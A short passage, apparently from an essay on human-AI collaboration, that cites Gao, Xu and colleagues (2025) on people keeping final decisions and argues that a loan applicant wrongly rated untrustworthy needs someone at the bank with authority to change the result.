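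Someone also has to settle the disagreement when a system wrongly rates a user as untrustworthy. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, describe collaboration with AI as running in both directions but insist that people should lead it and keep the final decision. This protects a dermatologist who can overrule the network, but it protects a loan applicant much less, because the person who makes the final decision works for the bank. Besides an explanation, the applicant would need someone at the bank with the authority to change the result.
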